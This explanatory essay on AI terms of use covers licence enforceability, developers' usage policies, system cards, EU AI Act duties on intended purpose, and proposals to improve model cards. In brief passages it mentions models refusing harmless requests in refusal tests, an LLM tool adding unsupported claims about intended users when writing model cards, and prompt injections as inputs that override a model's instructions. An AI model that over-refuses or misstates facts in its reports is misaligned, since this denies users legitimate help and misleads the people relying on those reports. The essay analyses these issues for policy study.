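OpenAI declined to put an ethical licence on GPT-2 because it did not think it could enforce one in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives legal reasons to share that doubt. Copyright law forbids people to copy a work without permission. A licence normally works by granting that permission on certain conditions, and someone who breaks them may lose it and become an infringer. But a model's weights are numbers produced by a training procedure, and a court might regard them as purely functional and therefore outside copyright. People would then not need the developer's permission under copyright law to copy them.

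The developer could still argue that the user had agreed to a contract, but Henderson and Lemley see two difficulties. Courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so if a licensed user posts a model's output online, a stranger who trains a new model on it is not bound by the contract.

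When the paper was written, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms. They had had clear opportunities. For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion prohibits harassment, yet people used the image generator to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but he did so under California's business law, which did not require the owners to have accepted a licence.

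McDuff and colleagues, who favour behavioural licences, also acknowledge that no court has tested the clauses. They are more concerned that developers cannot detect breaches. Existing software can find where a company has used licensed code, but is less able to show what the company uses it for. They suggest public forums for complaints, "fingerprints" that identify a model, and watermarks in its output. These would help to detect breaches involving a public chatbot. A fingerprint could show that the chatbot runs on BLOOM, and anyone could then ask it a medical question. Outsiders could not do this if an insurer used BLOOM internally to interpret patients' test results.

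A licence clause that nobody has enforced may still influence companies that want to avoid a dispute, but it offers little protection from people who intend harm. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. They see some benefit in unenforceable terms, because enforcing strict terms could deter researchers who test models in good faith and let companies block competitors. Their proposal suits uses that are harmful with any model, such as making fake sexual images. But a legislature is unlikely to pass a law about GPT-2's poor Bangla, so users would still depend on the developer to tell them about such faults.

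California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires developers' licences to make customers preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer who learns that a customer has disabled that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the customer must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers trusting licences too readily. But the customer's duty to stop is in the Act itself, so it should not depend entirely on whether copyright protects the weights.

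Some developers object to behavioural licences on principle. The open-source movement holds that people should be free to run software for any purpose, which is incompatible with a list of forbidden uses. Developers have also changed their minds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put use restrictions on its V3 model but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a behavioural licence to an open-source one and back again. Microsoft releases the weights of its Phi models under open-source licences and asks users to consider high-risk uses carefully. McDuff and colleagues trace this guidance for Phi-4 to the intended-use section of its model card. OpenAI had also combined advice with a permissive licence for GPT-2.

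### Usage policies

A developer that hosts its own model relies less on copyright to enforce limits on use, because it can close a customer's account. OpenAI once reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before launch. Under a usage policy, customers instead check their own products against a list of prohibitions, and the developer acts if it notices a breach.

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers in early 2024, including 12 who released the weights of their main models. He found 127 different prohibitions. The table lists some of them, with the number of policies that explicitly named each one.

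| Prohibited content or use | Policies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

Klyman counted a prohibition only if its wording nearly matched that of his category, so a developer that bans all illegal activity may prohibit some weapons without being counted as doing so. Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses and that of Writer, a smaller company, listed 14. A longer policy is not necessarily stricter, because a few broad clauses can cover as much as dozens of narrow ones.

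Because suppliers' policies differ, a downstream developer that writes speeches for election candidates might comply with one policy and breach another. Klyman warns that this variation could fragment the supply chain. A product that combines models from three companies has to comply with all three policies.

Usage policies resolve one problem with the OPT card, which excluded content moderation along with every other real-world deployment. Klyman notes that restrictions on content generally apply to requests to generate it, so a customer who is barred from having the model write racist abuse may still ask it to label abuse that somebody else wrote.

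Developers also use these policies to protect their business, a purpose the 2019 format did not have. Many forbid customers from using model output to train competing models. Henderson and Lemley remark that companies that trained on material scraped from the internet now want to prevent others from doing the same to them. A customer reading such a policy to learn what is dangerous will find safety and commercial rules in the same list.

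Klyman's main criticisms are that developers alone decide what is acceptable and that they rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. If a company prohibits disinformation, outsiders usually cannot find out how many accounts it closed for this last year. Strict enforcement can also hinder research, because researchers who test whether a model will write disinformation have to ask it to, and could lose their accounts as a result. Developers could exempt approved researchers, but they would then be choosing who examines them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

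Some governments have asked more of companies than others. Under rules China adopted in July 2023, companies that offer generative AI must act against users who break the law, for example by warning them or suspending their service. Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to state power. In the United States, companies have voluntarily committed to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted in model cards. Klyman found no enforcement requirement in those commitments.

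### System cards and refusals

Developers can also build some of their prohibitions into the model. OpenAI reported that it filtered GPT-4's training data to remove some content that violated its usage policies, and fine-tuned the model to refuse certain requests. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid categories of harm that, as Klyman shows, correspond to the prohibitions in the model's licence.

Unlike an out-of-scope entry, a model's refusals can be tested. Testers can send a model 1,000 requests that break the policy and 1,000 harmless ones, then count the prohibited requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses. These correspond to the misses and false alarms in the smile detector's card, and testers could compare them across languages or groups of users. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic described tests for false alarms, which measured how often Claude refused harmless requests because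 it misclassified them as violations.

Developers now report many such tests in system cards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. A model card in the 2019 format describes a trained model, while a system card also covers the safeguards around it, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. A system card suits a chat service, where the public uses the whole system, but is less informative for someone who downloads the weights and runs the model without the filters.

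Refusals cannot replace written rules about purpose. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to an ordinary one. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice may come from a plumber or a fraudster, and the model cannot reliably tell which. A hospital also cannot learn from refusal tests whether the developer considers the model suitable for calculating doses. A model might answer every question about doses and get one in ten wrong. It is unconfirmed whether the latest system cards for closed models keep a separate out-of-scope field where a hospital could look this up.

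The model card for Llama 4, which Meta released with downloadable weights in 2025, still has an out-of-scope field. According to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy and License Restrictions*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' terms, the card lists any use that breaks the law, the acceptable use policy or the licence as out of scope. BigScience did the reverse for BLOOM, drawing on model cards to write some of the licence's rules. Meta's entry adds nothing for a reader who already has the policy, and it fails the name-swapping test because Meta could write it for any model it licenses.

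Meta is more specific about languages. It says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that Llama 4 supports 12 languages for text, and that developers may fine-tune it for others if they comply with the licence. A firm in Dhaka can check whether Meta supports Bangla and, if not, know that it may adapt the model itself. Meta thus separates uses it has not prepared the model for from uses it forbids. Mitchell had asked for a similar distinction in her Senate testimony, and many out-of-scope fields lack it.

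### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives statements of intended use a legal effect that they never had on a model card. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose largely determines whether the system counts as high-risk. A tool for selecting job applicants is generally high-risk, so its provider has to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight.

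Because sales material counts as evidence of intended use, a company that advertises a product for screening applicants can't avoid these duties by excluding that use in its documentation. This closes a gap in the 2019 format, which gave readers little evidence of a developer's intentions beyond the card itself.

The Act also applies when someone changes a system's purpose. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants, for example, takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The chatbot's maker then has to give the firm information and technical help, unless the maker had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An out-of-scope statement can therefore relieve the maker of this duty. Widder and Nafus described developers who passed responsibility along the supply chain by habit, and the Act allows them to pass on part of it through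 such a statement. The statement also gives the firm a clear warning before it invests in the product.

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the EU AI Act has separate rules for them. Two annexes list what providers must document, and the 2025 Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can use to comply.

| Document | Who can receive it | Information about use |
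|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Intended tasks, the kinds of system others can build the model into, and acceptable use policies |
| Annex XII | Companies that build the model into their own systems | The same three subjects, along with technical requirements for integration |
| Model Documentation Form | Authorities and those companies, depending on the entry | A link to the policy or a statement that none exists; intended or restricted uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of system |

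These entries resemble the old fields, but neither annex requires a company to publish them. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to reach readers such as a job applicant rejected by an AI tool, but these annexes give that applicant no right to read which uses the model's maker considered suitable.

A provider can describe its intended uses or its restricted uses on the form, and need not describe both. A company could enter "translation, programming and customer support" and leave out that the model performs badly in some languages. It would have to disclose its acceptable use policy separately, but such policies mostly cover harmful purposes rather than weak performance. The entry on kinds of system could fill this gap if providers used it to name unsuitable systems.

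Many open models are exempt from both annexes. A model qualifies if it has a free and open-source licence and its maker publishes the weights and certain other information, unless it is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A small model released under a permissive licence, as GPT-2 was, would probably qualify, so its users would depend on whatever model card the developer chose to write.

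Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that neglect their documentation or give misleading information in response to a request. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A careless entry about intended tasks could therefore lead to a fine, though it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has acted over such an entry so far.

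The fines apply to the provider, not to a customer who ignores the provider's policy. Klyman, writing before the annexes were renumbered, noted that the Act requires companies to disclose their acceptable use policies but does not require them to enforce the policies or restrict any particular use. The annexes therefore make the rules easier for customers to find, but leave the developer to decide what happens when someone breaks them.

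### Proposals to mend the fields

Three groups of researchers have suggested changes to the documents themselves. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) propose splitting the documentation into four cards, for the use case, the data, the model and its operation. They based the cards partly on a draft of the AI Act and on interviews with certification experts. A developer would complete the use-case card first, before collecting data, which restores the order Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for classifiers. The scheme suits a car maker that wants software to inspect welds. The maker of a general-purpose model could not complete the use-case card, but its customers could.

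In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) at the software company Red Hat propose a public register of "hazards", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. They want model cards' entries on use to matter after release. Their approach comes from computer security, where researchers report flaws and a public register gives each one a number.

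To support this, they would change several parts of the card, including the entries on use. In the intended-use field, developers would also describe how the model should behave. Their example is an image generator whose pictures are "safe for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias". A new "Scope" entry would list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix. For example, a developer might declare that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections, inputs designed to override its instructions, are out of scope.

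Someone who found the image generator producing violent pictures could then cite the card when reporting the problem to the developer. If the developer rejected the report, that person could appeal to an independent panel. A report about a prompt injection in the unprotected language model would probably fail, because the developer had excluded the problem in advance. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also want cards in a standard, machine-readable format, so that a company's systems could check a model's card before letting staff deploy it.

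This would give use statements consequences that they lacked on the cards of GPT-2 and OPT, but it would also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that promised pictures free of demographic bias would invite reports that it could have dismissed if it had put bias out of scope. The panel would decide whether a fault fell within the stated scope, but the proposal would not stop a developer from setting the scope too narrowly. Customers might avoid a model with a long list of exclusions if they read the list and had a better model to choose.

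The third proposal is to have a language model write the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* kept the 2019 headings and tested two tools on 48 popular models with detailed cards. The first tool was instructed to rearrange existing text under the standard headings, add nothing, and write "Not available" where the original had no information. It kept a median of 93.8% of the content, but in 15 of the 48 cards it added unsupported content to the entry on intended users. Typically, it listed groups such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators when the original named only some of them or none.

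The researchers consider such additions vague, easy to correct and of minimal risk. They are probably right if the developer checks the draft. Anyone else would struggle to spot the error, because "businesses" is a plausible audience for almost any model. A company might take the word to mean that the developer had prepared the model for commercial use, when the developer had never considered it.

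The second tool wrote new cards from a model's files and any accompanying paper. The out-of-scope field was blank in 19 of the original cards and 16 of the new ones, so the tool must have filled it for at least three models whose developers had left it empty. Language models, including the one that had written the new cards, then checked whether the cards' statements matched the files, and found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. This check can confirm a known defect, such as poor results in a certain language, if the paper reports it, but it can't confirm that the developer decided against a use unless somebody wrote the decision down. If nobody did, the tool would be more useful if it left the field blank and asked the developer.
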